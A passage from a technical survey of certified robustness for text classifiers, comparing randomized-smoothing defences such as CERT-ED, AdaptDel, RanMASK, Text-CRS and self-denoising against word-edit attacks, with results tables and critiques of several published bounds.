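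*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) calls the set of possible originals the inverse ball. When all three kinds of edit are allowed, the inverse ball has the same shape as the attacker's set because every edit can be undone by a single edit, so the radius for mixed edits is the same in both directions.

*RS-Del* and *CERT-ED* count edits from the original to the text being certified, so their formula for insertions gives a radius of 21. *AdaptDel* counts in the opposite direction. Applying the *CERT-ED* insertion formula to future attacks on a clean text would also give 21, although seven inserted words may be enough to change the label.

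### Deletion compared with masking

Huang and colleagues compared CERT-ED with RanMASK on five datasets, using RoBERTa as the base classifier for both. At a rate of 90%, accuracy on unattacked texts and the median certified radius were as follows.

| Dataset | Undefended | RanMASK | CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 94.8% | 92.4%, 4 | 91.7%, 3 |
| IMDB | 93.5% | 86.9%, 2 | 88.3%, 2 |
| SpamAssassin | 98.0% | 97.7%, 6 | 97.8%, 6 |
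| LUN | 99.2% | 97.9%, 6 | 98.3%, 6 |
| SatNews | 94.2% | 92.1%, 4 | 93.2%, 5 |

Where the radii are equal, the CERT-ED certificate is stronger because it covers insertions and deletions as well as replacements. CERT-ED is also slightly more accurate on the four datasets with longer texts. The median radii for SpamAssassin and LUN are the largest possible at this rate.

On AG News, masking is better on both measures. Huang and colleagues suggest that masked copies preserve information about position and length, which matters more when the text is short. The number of words left probably also contributes. At this rate, RanMASK always leaves four words of a 38-word item visible, whereas random deletion leaves about four on average. About 2% of the copies made by deletion are empty and another 8% contain a single word, which makes a near-unanimous vote harder to reach.

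The IMDB results by text length fit this explanation. Among the shortest quarter of reviews, which average 92 words, RanMASK was slightly more accurate than CERT-ED, at 89.6% against 88.9%. Among the longest quarter, which average 461 words, CERT-ED was more accurate, at 87.3% against 81.9%. Huang and colleagues think long runs of mask symbols may confuse the model. RoBERTa also reads at most 512 tokens, so it may miss the end of a long masked review, while a copy shortened by deletion easily fits. The pattern is less clear on AG News, where RanMASK was also about a percentage point ahead on the longest items.

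Higher and lower deletion rates show how much each task can tolerate. Each cell gives the accuracy of CERT-ED and its median radius.

| Dataset | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 94.8%, 0 | 93.3%, 2 | 87.8%, 3 | 25.1%, 0 |
| IMDB | 94.3%, 0 | 89.6%, 1 | 85.6%, 3 | 68.0%, 6 |
| SpamAssassin | 98.2%, 0 | 97.8%, 3 | 97.8%, 10 | 84.2%, 25 |
| LUN | 99.3%, 0 | 98.9%, 3 | 96.1%, 10 | 86.9%, 19 |
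| SatNews | 95.0%, 0 | 95.6%, 2 | 92.1%, 8 | 85.8%, 16 |

At a 99% deletion rate, about two thirds of the copies of an average AG News item are empty, and the classifier does no better than guessing among the four topics. Spam filtering at 95% seems to offer the best tradeoff in the table, with a median radius of ten edits and almost no loss of accuracy. IMDB reviews are harder to protect, as they are with masking. Deleting a single "not" can reverse a review's sentiment, yet an edit-distance certificate requires the prediction to stay the same after that edit too.

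Deletion did not clearly help against attacks that insert words. Under BAE-I, which inserts words, CERT-ED had 71.1% accuracy on IMDB and RanMASK had 81.9%. But most of the BAE-I and Clare attacks on RanMASK ran out of time, which raised its measured accuracy. Huang and colleagues also tested both smoothed classifiers on texts that had fooled the undefended model, which removes the effect of the time limit. On the texts produced by BAE-I, CERT-ED scored 82.8% and RanMASK 82.3% on IMDB, and 87.0% and 83.4% on SatNews.

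### A deletion rate that depends on length

At a fixed deletion rate of 90%, a 20-word sentence keeps two words on average and a 500-word article keeps 50. The sentence may have lost the words needed to classify it, while the article could probably lose many more and still be classified correctly. Yet neither can have a certified radius above six edits, because the largest possible radius depends only on the deletion rate. A rate chosen for texts of average length therefore lowers accuracy on short texts and limits robustness on long ones.

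In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues let the rate increase with the number of words n:

deletion rate = max( p_min, 1 − k/n ).

Above a certain length, the noise keeps k words on average, however long the text is. In the experiments, k is the number of words that a text of average length would keep at the minimum deletion rate, p_min. For IMDB with a minimum of 90%, k is 23. A review of 231 words or fewer has a deletion rate of about 0.90, and one of 460 words has a rate of 0.95, which raises the largest possible radius from 6 to 13. Short texts still lose words at the minimum rate, because no certificate would be possible if the rate were too low.

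The earlier proof no longer works, because inserting or deleting a word now changes the deletion rate for the whole text. If an attacker added one word to the 460-word review, a fixed rate of 0.95 would multiply the probability of every shared copy by 0.95. With the adaptive rate, the factor depends on how many words survive. It is about 0.98 for copies with 10 words, 0.95 for 23 and 0.91 for 40. A worst-case classifier would give the correct label to the longest copies, which lose the largest share of their probability.

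The bound again fills the cheapest copies first, with these changes:

1. Subtract from the class share the most that copies with unshared words could have contributed. At deletion rate ψ, this leaves p − 1 + ψ^(n − l) to distribute among patterns that keep only shared words.
2. Group those patterns by the number of words they keep. All patterns in a group have the same probability and the same likelihood ratio, and the group for i words contains C(l, i) of them.
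3. If the edited text has a higher deletion rate, start with the patterns that keep the most words. If it has a lower rate, start with those that keep the fewest.
4. Take patterns until they account for the required share, rounding down to whole patterns in the last group. Then add up their probabilities under the edited text.

This is a bounded knapsack problem, in which each kind of item is in limited supply. The rounding can lower the bound slightly but keeps it valid. At a fixed rate, the result typically differs from the *RS-Del* bound by less than 10⁻⁷.

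A similar calculation gives the highest possible share for the runner-up. Both bounds depend only on the class shares, the lengths of the two texts and the length of their common subsequence. To check a radius, the defender goes through every way of dividing it into insertions, deletions and replacements. For ten edits there are 66 combinations, and none requires running the classifier again. The deletion rate could depend on the words, but the defender would then have to check every possible edited text separately.

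The paper's pseudocode contains an error that anyone implementing the method would need to correct. It returns the first radius that fails the check instead of the previous one, which the accompanying text correctly specifies. The experiments seem to have used the correct version, because the mean radius on IMDB was 0.34 with a minimum rate of 50%, whereas the faulty version would have assigned a radius of at least one to nearly every correctly labelled review.

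### Calibrating the rate for each length

AdaptDel+ replaces the single k with a separate value for each range of text lengths. Huang and colleagues divided IMDB reviews into 16 ranges and SpamAssassin e-mails into four. Because the values of k were not yet known during training, they trained the base classifier with random deletion rates between 70% and 99%. They then calibrated each range as follows:

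1. Draw a sample of training texts from the range, 200 for most datasets and 50 for SpamAssassin.
2. For a candidate k, find the largest radius at which certified accuracy on the sample is still at least 75%. For Yelp, a harder dataset of reviews with five star ratings, the requirement was 40%.
3. Narrow down k with golden-section search, which compares two candidates at a time and discards the part of the interval beyond the worse one. If both reach the same radius, the one with higher certified accuracy wins.

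A poor choice of k can make the radii small but can't make a certificate false, since the rate still depends only on length and the bound accounts for every change in the rate. Texts near the border between two length ranges can be harder to certify. Suppose the noise keeps 20 words on average in texts of up to 300 words and 30 in longer texts. Adding one word to a 300-word text would then change the number of surviving words so much that a class share of 0.95 could fall to about 0.3, and the text could not be certified against a single edit. The calibration does not account for this because it tests each k as if it applied to texts of every length. Huang and colleagues report that the calibrated values do not always increase with length, and they suggest smoothing them.

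The table gives accuracy and mean certified radius. (The paper's own results table has the wrong dataset names on the IMDB and SpamAssassin rows, as the accuracies of the undefended models show.)

| Dataset | CERT-ED, 90% | AdaptDel, minimum 90% | AdaptDel, minimum 95% | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 58.6%, 0.75 | 57.0%, 0.99 | 48.4%, 1.41 | 56.2%, 0.77 |
| IMDB | 88.3%, 2.35 | 88.0%, 2.86 | 85.3%, 4.26 | 88.1%, 2.77 |
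| SpamAssassin | 97.8%, 5.03 | 97.7%, 6.25 | 97.7%, 11.58 | 96.9%, 12.35 |
| LUN | 98.2%, 4.94 | 97.9%, 5.65 | 96.2%, 9.64 | 95.1%, 10.69 |

With a minimum deletion rate of 90%, AdaptDel increases the mean radius by 14% to 32% over CERT-ED and lowers accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points. Part of the gain comes from deleting more, because its rate rises above that minimum for long texts. On Yelp and IMDB, nearly all of the improvement is in the longest quarter of the texts, and the results for shorter texts are mixed.

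AdaptDel+ more than doubles the mean radius that CERT-ED reaches on SpamAssassin and LUN with a fixed deletion rate of 90%, but that rate is a weak baseline for these datasets. At 95%, CERT-ED reaches a median radius of ten edits on both, with higher accuracy than AdaptDel+. The paper's headline claim that the median certificate covers up to 30 orders of magnitude more texts relies on the same weak baseline. On SpamAssassin, the advantage over CERT-ED shrinks to about six orders of magnitude when CERT-ED also deletes 95% of the words. AdaptDel with a minimum deletion rate of 95% has a radius within about one edit of AdaptDel+'s on both datasets and is more accurate.

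AdaptDel+ is most clearly useful when nobody yet knows what deletion rate the classifier can tolerate on a dataset, because the calibration finds one automatically. On LUN, however, it did worse than the other methods on the shortest quarter of texts, which Huang and colleagues attribute to an unstable search.

Huang and colleagues ran five attack programs on 200 texts from each of three datasets, and AdaptDel, which adapts its deletion rate, was about as accurate under attack as CERT-ED. Against TextFooler on IMDB, for example, AdaptDel was 48.5% accurate and CERT-ED 53.0%, a difference that could be due to chance with only 200 texts.

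## Certifying against reordered words with random permutation

An edit-distance certificate counts a moved word as two edits, a deletion and an insertion, so an attacker who rearranges a whole sentence soon exceeds the certified radius. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the WordReorder attack cut the accuracy of an undefended BERT classifier to 49.4% on AG News, 7.5% on IMDB and 5.3% on two-label Amazon reviews. ChatGPT classified between 53% and 63% of the successful rearrangements, depending on the dataset, as keeping their original meaning. Text-CRS, which the group presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024, defends against such attacks with random shuffling as its smoothing noise.

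### Shuffling the whole text

The four-word review "good film not bad" has 24 orderings, and uniform random permutation produces each with probability 1/24. If an attacker rearranges the review to "bad film not good", the noise still produces the same 24 orderings with the same probabilities. Both texts therefore have identical class shares, and the smoothed classifier must give them the same label.

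In the general bound, every copy has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the loss is zero. Any lead for the top label is therefore enough to certify a text against all reorderings. A 43-word news item with no repeated words has about 6 × 10⁵² possible orderings.

The drawback is that the smoothed classifier can't use word order. The first review is praise and the second is a complaint, so it must misclassify one of them. Sorting the words alphabetically before classification gives the same guarantee without random noise. Shuffling is more useful in combination with other noise, as in Text-CRS's defences against insertion and deletion.

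Training on shuffled text reduces accuracy surprisingly little on the usual datasets. BERT trained on fully shuffled texts was 93.4% accurate on AG News, 94.3% on Amazon and 92.0% on IMDB, compared with 93.7%, 94.4% and 91.5% after ordinary training. Topic and sentiment evidently depend mostly on which words occur. Accuracy would probably fall much more on a task that depends on word order, such as working out who sued whom.

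### Shuffling within groups

Shuffling only within groups of neighbouring words preserves some order. With groups of two, "good film not bad" has four possible copies, and "not" stays next to "bad" in all of them. The certificate covers any reordering within the groups at no loss, but not one that moves words between groups. If an attacker swaps the two middle words, the groups become "good not" and "film bad", so the original and attacked texts have no copies in common.

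Text-CRS draws the groups at random from all positions. In the four-word review, the two words that an attacker swaps land in the same pair a third of the time, and the swap then has no effect. A class share can therefore fall by at most the remaining two thirds. Random groups also preserve little order, because a word can end up almost anywhere in the text. This may be one reason accuracy hardly changed with group size in the experiments.

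For this noise, Zhang and colleagues give the radius

λ × (top share − runner-up share),

where 2λ is the group length in their experiments. The radius limits the total movement, which is the number of positions each word moves, added up over all words. Swapping two neighbours is a movement of 2, the smallest possible.

*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula as a known result for images, where the noise adds an independent random number between −λ and λ to every pixel value. The Text-CRS proof treats word positions the same way, as numbers that each receive independent noise. But shuffled words have to exchange places, so their movements aren't independent, and the proof doesn't apply to them.

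The formula can fail, for example on a text of 256 different words with groups of 64, one of the published settings. If we start at any position in a copy, go to the position its word held in the original, and keep repeating this step, we return to the start within 64 steps, whatever groups the noise has drawn. If an attacker swaps two neighbouring words before the noise is applied, about 38% of the copies contain a longer walk. A base classifier could answer "positive" on a random 80% of the copies without walks longer than 64 steps and "negative" on all others. Its positive share is 0.80 on the original, so the formula certifies a total movement of up to 19. A single swap is a movement of only 2, yet it lowers the share to about 0.49 and changes the label. No real classifier counts such walks, but the certificate is supposed to hold for any base classifier.

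When the group is the whole text, the formula errs in the other direction by still limiting the movement to at most λ, even though no reordering can change the class shares. Full shuffling reduces accuracy so little on these datasets that there is little reason to use smaller groups.

### Noise and radius for each operation

Text-CRS represents a text as a table with a fixed number of rows, n. Each row holds the embedding of one word, and blank rows of zeros pad short texts. Every attack consists of a permutation, which reorders the rows, and a change to some of the embeddings. For example, if the table for "I like the movie" has one blank row at the end, an attacker can insert "really" by writing its embedding into that row and moving the row to second place.

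| Operation | Smoothing noise | Unit of the radius |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym substitution | random synonyms, close ones more often | sum of synonym ranks |
| Reordering | shuffling within groups or the whole text | total positions moved |
| Insertion | full shuffling, plus Gaussian noise on the embeddings | Euclidean distance between embeddings |
| Deletion | full shuffling, plus random blanking of words | deleted words |

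The theorems for insertion and deletion also limit the total positions moved, so each of these certificates has two radii.

**Synonym substitution.** The noise ranks a word's synonyms by similarity and picks them with probabilities that fall in steps, like a staircase. With s for the size of the synonym list and ε = 5/s, the radius is the larger of

ln(top share / runner-up share) / (2ε) and −ln(1 − top share + runner-up share) / ε.

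Replacing a word with its closest synonym uses up 1 unit of the radius, and replacing it with its fourth closest uses up 4. A radius of 200 therefore covers an attack that replaces every word of a 50-word text with any of its four closest synonyms. With two labels and the largest list in the experiments, 250 synonyms, certifying this radius requires a class share of about 0.991.

The proof assumes that a word and its synonyms lie on one line, and that replacing the word only shifts the staircase along it. In use, the defender doesn't know the original word and has to look up the synonyms of the attacker's word, which may be quite different from the original word's. If "fine" replaces "good", the noise may produce "thin" and "delicate", which it could not have produced from "good". SAFER accounts for such differences through the overlaps between perturbation sets. The staircase bound has no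 corresponding term, so it isn't valid for ordinary synonym lists.

**Insertion.** Here the noise shuffles the whole text and adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every number in the table. The embedding radius is the one from image classification,

(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(top share) − Φ⁻¹(runner-up share)).

The radius limits the distance between the inserted words and what they displace, which is either blank rows or, if the table is full, the last words of the text. With two labels, 100,000 noisy copies that all receive the same label, and the strongest noise used for BERT (σ = 1.5), the radius is about 5.7.

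To relate such radii to word changes, Zhang and colleagues measured how far 65,713 words are from their nearest neighbours. For BERT, a radius of 2 covered about 53% of the distances to the five closest words and 11% of those to the fifty closest. For the GloVe vectors used with their other model, a radius of 0.2 covered about 7% of the distances to the three closest. These percentages apply to replacing a word with a similar one. Inserting a word pushes a blank or an unrelated word off the end of the text, so the distance is usually larger.

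**Deletion.** The noise shuffles the whole text and blanks each word with probability p, which is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 in the experiments. The published radius is the largest δ for which

C(z, δ) ≤ top share / runner-up share,

where z is the largest number of blanked words whose probability is no greater than the runner-up's share. In practice, z is almost always n, because blanking every word is extremely unlikely. Taken literally, the formula would then allow the attacker to delete the entire text, since C(n, n) = 1. The sensible reading is to count up from δ = 1 and stop before the first failure.

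Even on that reading, the formula can produce a false certificate. Suppose the text is "utterly brilliant", p is 0.3, and the base classifier outputs "positive" when "brilliant" is visible and "negative" otherwise. The positive share is 0.70, which is 2.33 times the negative share, and C(2, 1) is 2, so the formula certifies one deletion. But deleting "brilliant" reduces the positive share to zero. The proof fails because it accounts only for how many words are blank, while a base classifier's output can also depend on which words are blank.

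### Reported accuracies

Zhang and colleagues certified 500 texts from each dataset at 99.9% confidence. Their base classifiers were BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a text word by word. The table gives certified accuracy at the weakest and strongest noise. The "Undefended" column gives ordinary accuracy on the full test set, so certified accuracy on the 500 texts can exceed it.

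| Dataset and model | Undefended | Substitution | Reordering | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, LSTM | 91.8% | 88.8%, 87.0% | 92.4%, 92.4% | 88.6%, 82.8% | 91.2%, 88.4% |
| AG News, BERT | 93.7% | 92.8%, 91.2% | 95.6%, 94.4% | 93.6%, 91.2% | 94.6%, 92.8% |
| Amazon, LSTM | 89.8% | 82.6%, 83.6% | 87.2%, 88.4% | 85.2%, 75.6% | 88.8%, 87.2% |
| Amazon, BERT | 94.4% | 93.6%, 87.6% | 94.8%, 93.8% | 94.4%, 89.0% | 93.8%, 88.6% |
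| IMDB, LSTM | 86.2% | 84.0%, 78.8% | 88.8%, 83.4% | 82.2%, 71.4% | 86.0%, 84.8% |
| IMDB, BERT | 91.5% | 89.6%, 78.8% | 92.2%, 91.8% | 90.8%, 84.0% | 91.4%, 89.2% |

These figures look much better than certified accuracies from other methods, mainly because they don't refer to a fixed number of edits. The procedure counts a text as certified when the lower confidence limit on its class share exceeds one half, which makes the radius positive but possibly too small to cover a single edit. Only the reordering figures at the strongest noise are simple to interpret, because full shuffling protects these texts against every reordering.

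The same caution applies to the comparison with SAFER, the baseline for synonym substitution. Text-CRS scored higher in 17 of the 18 settings, for example 89.6% against 86.4% for BERT on IMDB at the weakest noise. But a SAFER certificate covers swaps of every word in the text, while a Text-CRS certificate may have a radius close to zero. If each method was scored by its own rules, the difference is weak evidence of which one is more robust.

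A further test used texts that had already fooled the undefended models. On average, Text-CRS correctly labelled and certified 86.9% of the reordered texts, 79.3% of those with inserted synonyms and 77.1% of those with deleted words. SAFER has no certificates for these attacks, but it labelled 80.0%, 71.8% and 66.8% correctly. The attacks targeted other models, so they were weaker than direct attacks on Text-CRS would have been. Each certificate also covers a range of edits to the attacked text, and that range may not include the original.

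### The dispute over insertion and deletion

Huang and colleagues left Text-CRS out of the experiments in *CERT-ED* because they concluded that it can't certify even one arbitrary insertion or deletion in a text of more than two words. Their argument for deletion is as follows:

1. Deleting the first word of an n-word text turns it into a blank, which moves n − 1 places to the end.
2. Each of the other n − 1 words moves forward by one place, so the total movement is 2(n − 1). For r words deleted at the front, it is 2r(n − r) as long as r is at most half of n.
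3. The largest movement that Text-CRS can certify is n, even if all copies vote alike.
4. Since 2(n − 1) exceeds n whenever n is greater than 2, the certificate doesn't cover this deletion.

The arithmetic is right, and the actual limit may be lower. The theorems for insertion and deletion set λ to n, which gives the limit in step 3. But the settings in the paper and in Zhang and colleagues' published code define the shuffled length as 2λ, with values of 64, 128 and 256. The widest setting therefore has a λ of 128 and can certify a movement of at most 128, while deleting the first word of a 256-word text causes a movement of 510.

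The objection is too strong for shorter texts, because blank rows are interchangeable. If a 43-word news item is in a 256-row table, the new blank only has to move just past the last word. The total movement is 84, which even the lower limit allows if the top share is above about 0.83.

Text-CRS shuffles the entire text in its insertion and deletion experiments, so moving words can't change the class shares, whether the total movement is 2 or 510. The paper's proof for combined attacks relies on this fact. Its theorems for insertion and deletion still include the limit on movement, and Huang and colleagues applied that limit as written. Their objection therefore holds against the published condition, but it doesn't show that the noise fails to protect against deletion.

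Once the movement of words is accounted for, the earlier bound for deleted words under random deletion applies here, with p as the deletion rate. At a top share of 0.95, it certifies one deleted word for p = 0.3, three for p = 0.5 and six for p = 0.7. The published formula would certify none for a 43-word text, because it requires the top share to be at least 43 times the runner-up's. The earlier bound assumes that the text fits into the table. In a longer text, deleting a word brings a new one into the last row, which amounts to replacing a word and does more damage.

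Even with full shuffling, the certificate doesn't cover arbitrary insertions. Huang and colleagues' second objection is that covering r arbitrary inserted words requires an embedding radius of at least √r times the largest distance between any two word embeddings. They report that the radii in Text-CRS are smaller than this distance, so they don't cover even one arbitrary word. The requirement may be somewhat too strict for short texts, where an inserted word displaces a blank, but the certificate still covers only words whose embeddings are close enough to those of the words or blanks they displace.

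The blanking noise that Text-CRS uses for deletion would work better here too. If there is a blank row for each inserted word, the bound for insertions under random deletion also applies. With a top share of 0.95, it certifies one arbitrary inserted word at p = 0.7. At p = 0.9, it certifies six, as random deletion does, and the certificate holds even if the attacker also puts the words in any order. Text-CRS did not test blanking rates above 0.7.

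The Text-CRS team doesn't appear to have published a reply. Huang and colleagues repeated their objection in *AdaptDel* (2025). *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) credits Text-CRS with verifying against substitutions, insertions, deletions and reorderings, and doesn't mention the dispute in its survey of earlier work.

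## Training the base classifier on masked or altered text

The noise determines how far an edit can lower a class share, but the starting share depends on the base classifier. For a 43-word news item with four visible words, a share of 0.65 certifies one replaced word and a share of 0.95 certifies five. Once the noise is fixed, better training is the main way to enlarge the certified radius.

A classifier trained only on ordinary text does badly on heavily altered copies. At 90% masking, it receives 39 mask symbols and perhaps the words "season", "for", "team" and "this". Much lighter masking also lowers accuracy. In *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) masked 5% of the words in each text and asked Alpaca, a 2023 language model that follows written instructions, for the label. Without any training on masked text,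 its accuracy on SST-2 fell from 89% to 84%. They also sent altered requests to a chat model, Vicuna. With 30% of the words masked, it answered 14% of one set of requests by saying it did not understand them. With 30% of the characters altered, that share was 76%.

Poor training can't make a certificate false. The proof covers every classifier with the measured class share, regardless of how training produced that share. A badly trained classifier has low shares and gets a small radius or none. The defender only has to finish training before drawing the copies for the certificate and leave the classifier unchanged afterward. The second condition is easy to overlook when a company offers the model over the internet, where any update by the company voids all earlier certificates.

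### Training with the noise used for certification

The usual remedy is to train on copies altered in the same way as those that will later vote. In symbols, training looks for the network f that minimizes

the average of loss( f(T(x)), y ) over all training texts x with label y and all random alterations T(x).

Zeng and colleagues do this as follows for masking:

1. Start from a network that has already learned to fill in masked words, such as BERT or RoBERTa.
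2. For each batch of training texts, draw new random masks at the rate planned for certification.
3. Compare the network's answers on the masked copies with the original labels and adjust its weights.

Redrawing the masks prevents the network from memorizing particular masked copies. A 43-word text has 123,410 possible copies with four visible words, so a hundred passes through the training data cover only a tiny fraction of them.

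The result of training is easy to check before certifying anything, because the proportion of single random copies that the base classifier labels correctly estimates the average class share of the correct label. However, two sets of texts with the same average can have very different certified radii. If every 43-word text has a share of 0.80, they all have a certified radius of three words. If four fifths of the texts have a share of 1 and the rest have 0, the average is also 0.80, but the first group has a radius of six words and the rest are misclassified.

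The advantage that masking gets from RoBERTa's pretraining on masked text doesn't seem to be essential. Huang and colleagues trained the same model on texts with deleted words, which its pretraining did not include, and their method, CERT-ED, was at least as accurate as masking on most of their datasets.

The two groups trained RoBERTa with similar settings, but Huang and colleagues allowed far more passes through the data.

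| Setting | Zeng and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | AdamW | AdamW |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁵, cosine decay | 2 × 10⁻⁵, linear decay after 10 warm-up epochs |
| Weight decay | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Texts per batch | 32 | 32 |
| Gradient clipping | between −1 and 1 | norm of at most 1 |
| Passes through the data (epochs) | at most 20 | at most 200, ending after 25 without a lower validation loss |

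Noise can make training slower or faster. On AG News, Huang and colleagues needed 65 epochs without noise, 105 with 90% masking and 100 with 90% deletion. But deletion shortens the text, so each epoch took less than half as long as with masking. From their figures, training on all five datasets took about 18 hours without noise, 35 hours with masking and 12.5 hours with deletion on one A100 graphics processor.

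### How many telling words a text needs

Training can't recover information that the noise has removed. Suppose a 43-word news item contains some words that reveal its topic, and the classifier needs to see only one of them. If each copy leaves four words visible, the proportion of copies that show at least one revealing word is as follows.

| Telling words in the text | Copies showing at least one |
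|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 67% |
| 15 | 83% |
| 20 | 93% |

The formula for the loss from replaced words also applies to telling words, the ones that indicate the correct label. Masking hides all of them exactly as often as it hides an equal number of attacked words, so a text needs many more telling words than the attacker can replace. News items often have enough, while opinions tend to depend on fewer words.

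Zeng and colleagues give the example of a sentence in which only the word "love" shows sentiment. The vote is correct as long as the noise hides "love" in less than half of the copies. At 70% masking, "love" is visible in only 30% of copies, so the result depends on how the base classifier labels copies with only neutral words. If it labels them all negative, the smoothed classifier gets this sentence wrong, and if it labels them all positive, the smoothed classifier gets this sentence right but misclassifies a similar one in which only "hate" shows sentiment.

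The SST-2 classifier was still 83.3% accurate with 70% of the text masked, so few real sentences can be this extreme. Most must contain several clues, or words that look neutral but occur more often in one kind of review.

### The collapse on IMDB

At 95% masking, Huang and colleagues' RanMASK classifier was 50.00% accurate on IMDB, compared with 85.58% for CERT-ED, which deleted words at the same rate.

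The masked classifier had apparently learned to give every review the same label. Half of the test reviews are positive, so a constant label is correct 50.00% of the time. The published certificates fit this explanation. Misclassified reviews count as having a radius of zero, so if they make up exactly half of the test set, the median is the average of zero and the smallest radius among the correctly classified reviews. The published median of 2 words therefore implies that this smallest radius is 4 words.

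Huang and colleagues also report the median logarithm of the number of texts that a certificate covers. In this setting it is 9.40, half of 18.8, which is the logarithm of the number of four-word texts that RoBERTa's 50,265 vocabulary entries can form. Both medians seem to come from a single four-word review. Masking at 95% hides that review completely, so the radius of two words is not evidence of robustness.

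The collapse must come from the network or its training, not from missing information. Masking and deletion both leave about 12 words of an average review, and masking also preserves their positions. A network that ignored the mask symbols would therefore have as much information as CERT-ED.

The same training at 95% masking worked on SpamAssassin e-mails and on the longer SatNews articles, so confusion from too many mask symbols, which Huang and colleagues suspect, can't fully explain the failure. The combination of many masks and few opinion words may have caused it. If most copies contain no clear opinion, always giving the same answer is hard to improve on early in training, and the network may still be doing this when training stops. Huang and colleagues did not tune the settings for each model, so a different learning rate or random start might have prevented the failure. Another option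 would be to start from the weights of the model trained successfully at 90% masking.

RanMASK's failure on SST-2 at 90% masking may have a similar cause. Zeng and colleagues attribute it to the loss of sentiment words, but the two words left in a typical sentence should still give some information about its sentiment. On IMDB, CERT-ED was still 68% accurate when it deleted 99% of the words, leaving about two in an average review.

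### Repairing each copy before classification

Fine-tuning a large language model is expensive, and for many commercial models outsiders can't change the weights at all. The alternative is denoising, which repairs each altered copy before the classifier sees it. In image classification, the denoiser is usually a separately trained network. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising*, instead ask the language model that does the classifying to repair the text first. Ji and colleagues, a largely overlapping team, presented the method at the NAACL conference in 2024. It works as follows:

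1. Mask randomly chosen words.
2. At masking rates up to 60%, show Alpaca some examples of masked and completed sentences and ask it to replace each mask with a suitable word. From 70% upwards, delete the mask symbols instead, because guesses based on so few words would often change the meaning.
3. Ask Alpaca for the label of the repaired copy.
4. Repeat this for 500 copies and take the majority label.

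The masking certificate remains valid with a denoiser because the denoiser and the classifier together form the base classifier. When the original and the attacked text produce the same masked copy, the denoiser gets the same input and the final label is the same. If the denoiser guesses badly or rewrites visible words, the class share may fall, but the proof still holds. The denoiser can also make random choices, since identical masked copies still have the same probability of each label.

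This argument requires three things:

- The denoiser sees only the masked copy, and not the words behind the masks.
- It processes each copy separately, with new random choices each time.
- Every copy counts towards the total, whatever the denoiser makes of it.

Self-denoising meets all three conditions. Putting several copies into one prompt to save money would violate the second condition, because one copy could then influence the label of another. However, self-denoising's published certificates use RanMASK's estimate of the factor β, so some may be too large.

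### Where the gains from self-denoising come from

Ji and colleagues certified 100 texts from each dataset. They report that self-denoising improved certified accuracy over plain masking by 11.5% on SST-2 and 26.3% on AG News when the attacker could replace 5% of the words. These are probably relative increases, because their percentages for accuracy under attack are relative. For each size of attack, they chose the masking rate that worked best on separate validation texts.

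| Words the attacker may replace | SST-2, masking | SST-2, self-denoising | AG News, masking | AG News, self-denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 2% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| 3% | 10% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| 4% | 10% | 30% | 70% | 80% |
| 5% | 80% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| 10% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Masking rates of 50% or less can't certify a prediction against even one replaced word, yet they worked best when the attacker could replace only the smallest share of words. This is probably because 4% of a 19-word sentence is less than one word, so the attacker can't change anything and certified accuracy is just ordinary accuracy. The best masking rate jumps to 70% or 80% roughly where the attacker's limit reaches a whole word, at 5% of words on SST-2 and 3% on AG News.

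At those rates, self-denoising only deletes the mask symbols and no longer uses the language model to fill gaps. The gains against real edits therefore come from the deletion, which takes almost no computation and may help other models too. Deleting the symbols before training and classification would have given the RanMASK classifier on IMDB much the same input as CERT-ED, while keeping RanMASK's certificate against replaced words.

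The table also shows that each certified accuracy curve combines results from several smoothed classifiers, one for each masking rate. A defender must choose one rate in advance, so a single classifier may not reach all the published values.

Filling the gaps did help in Ji and colleagues' tests under attack, which used 5% masking and 200 texts.

| Method, with Alpaca | SST-2, no attack | SST-2, DeepWordBug | AG News, no attack | AG News, DeepWordBug |
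|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.0% | 52.0% | 85.0% | 58.5% |
| SAFER | 85.0% | 57.0% | 83.0% | 55.5% |
| Masking | 84.0% | 52.5% | 82.0% | 58.0% |
| Self-denoising | 90.0% | 64.5% | 84.0% | 70.0% |

Such light noise gives no certificate and can stall attack programs. Plain masking used the same rate, however, so the difference between the last two rows suggests that Alpaca handles completed sentences better than sentences with gaps. Under another attack, TextBugger, self-denoising beat masking by 13 percentage points on AG News. On SST-2 it beat SAFER by only 1.5 points, a difference too small to mean much with 200 texts.

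Filling the gaps is slow, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge. With 500 copies of a text, Alpaca has to write 500 complete sentences and then classify each one, which takes 1,000 runs.

### When clustering breaks the certificate

*CluCERT* (December 2025) saves time by filling the gaps with synonyms from local word lists, so the language model is used only for classification. It was about 6.8 times as fast as self-denoising for 1,000 copies of a text. But the synonyms depend on the hidden words, which violates the first condition, and CluCERT counts only the largest group of similar copies, which violates the third.

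The grouping also invalidates the confidence level. CluCERT uses the Clopper-Pearson method, which assumes that every counted vote is drawn independently from the same distribution over labels, but whether a vote counts depends on all the other copies.

Suppose 51% of a text's copies belong to one group, in which 90% of the votes are positive, and 49% belong to another, in which 30% are. In a sample of 1,000 copies, the first group will usually be larger, and its votes will be enough to certify "positive" with high confidence. In about a quarter of samples, the second group will be larger and the smoothed classifier will return "negative". The label can therefore change without any attack, even though the certificate gives 95% confidence that it withstands several edits.

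In the experiments, CluCERT also used a BERT model to filter out copies whose meaning differed too much from the input text. An attacker who changes the input may therefore change whether the same copy passes the filter. The certificate also uses RanMASK's estimate of β, on the doubtful assumption that the classifier's vote is roughly independent of whether a copy shows an attacked word.

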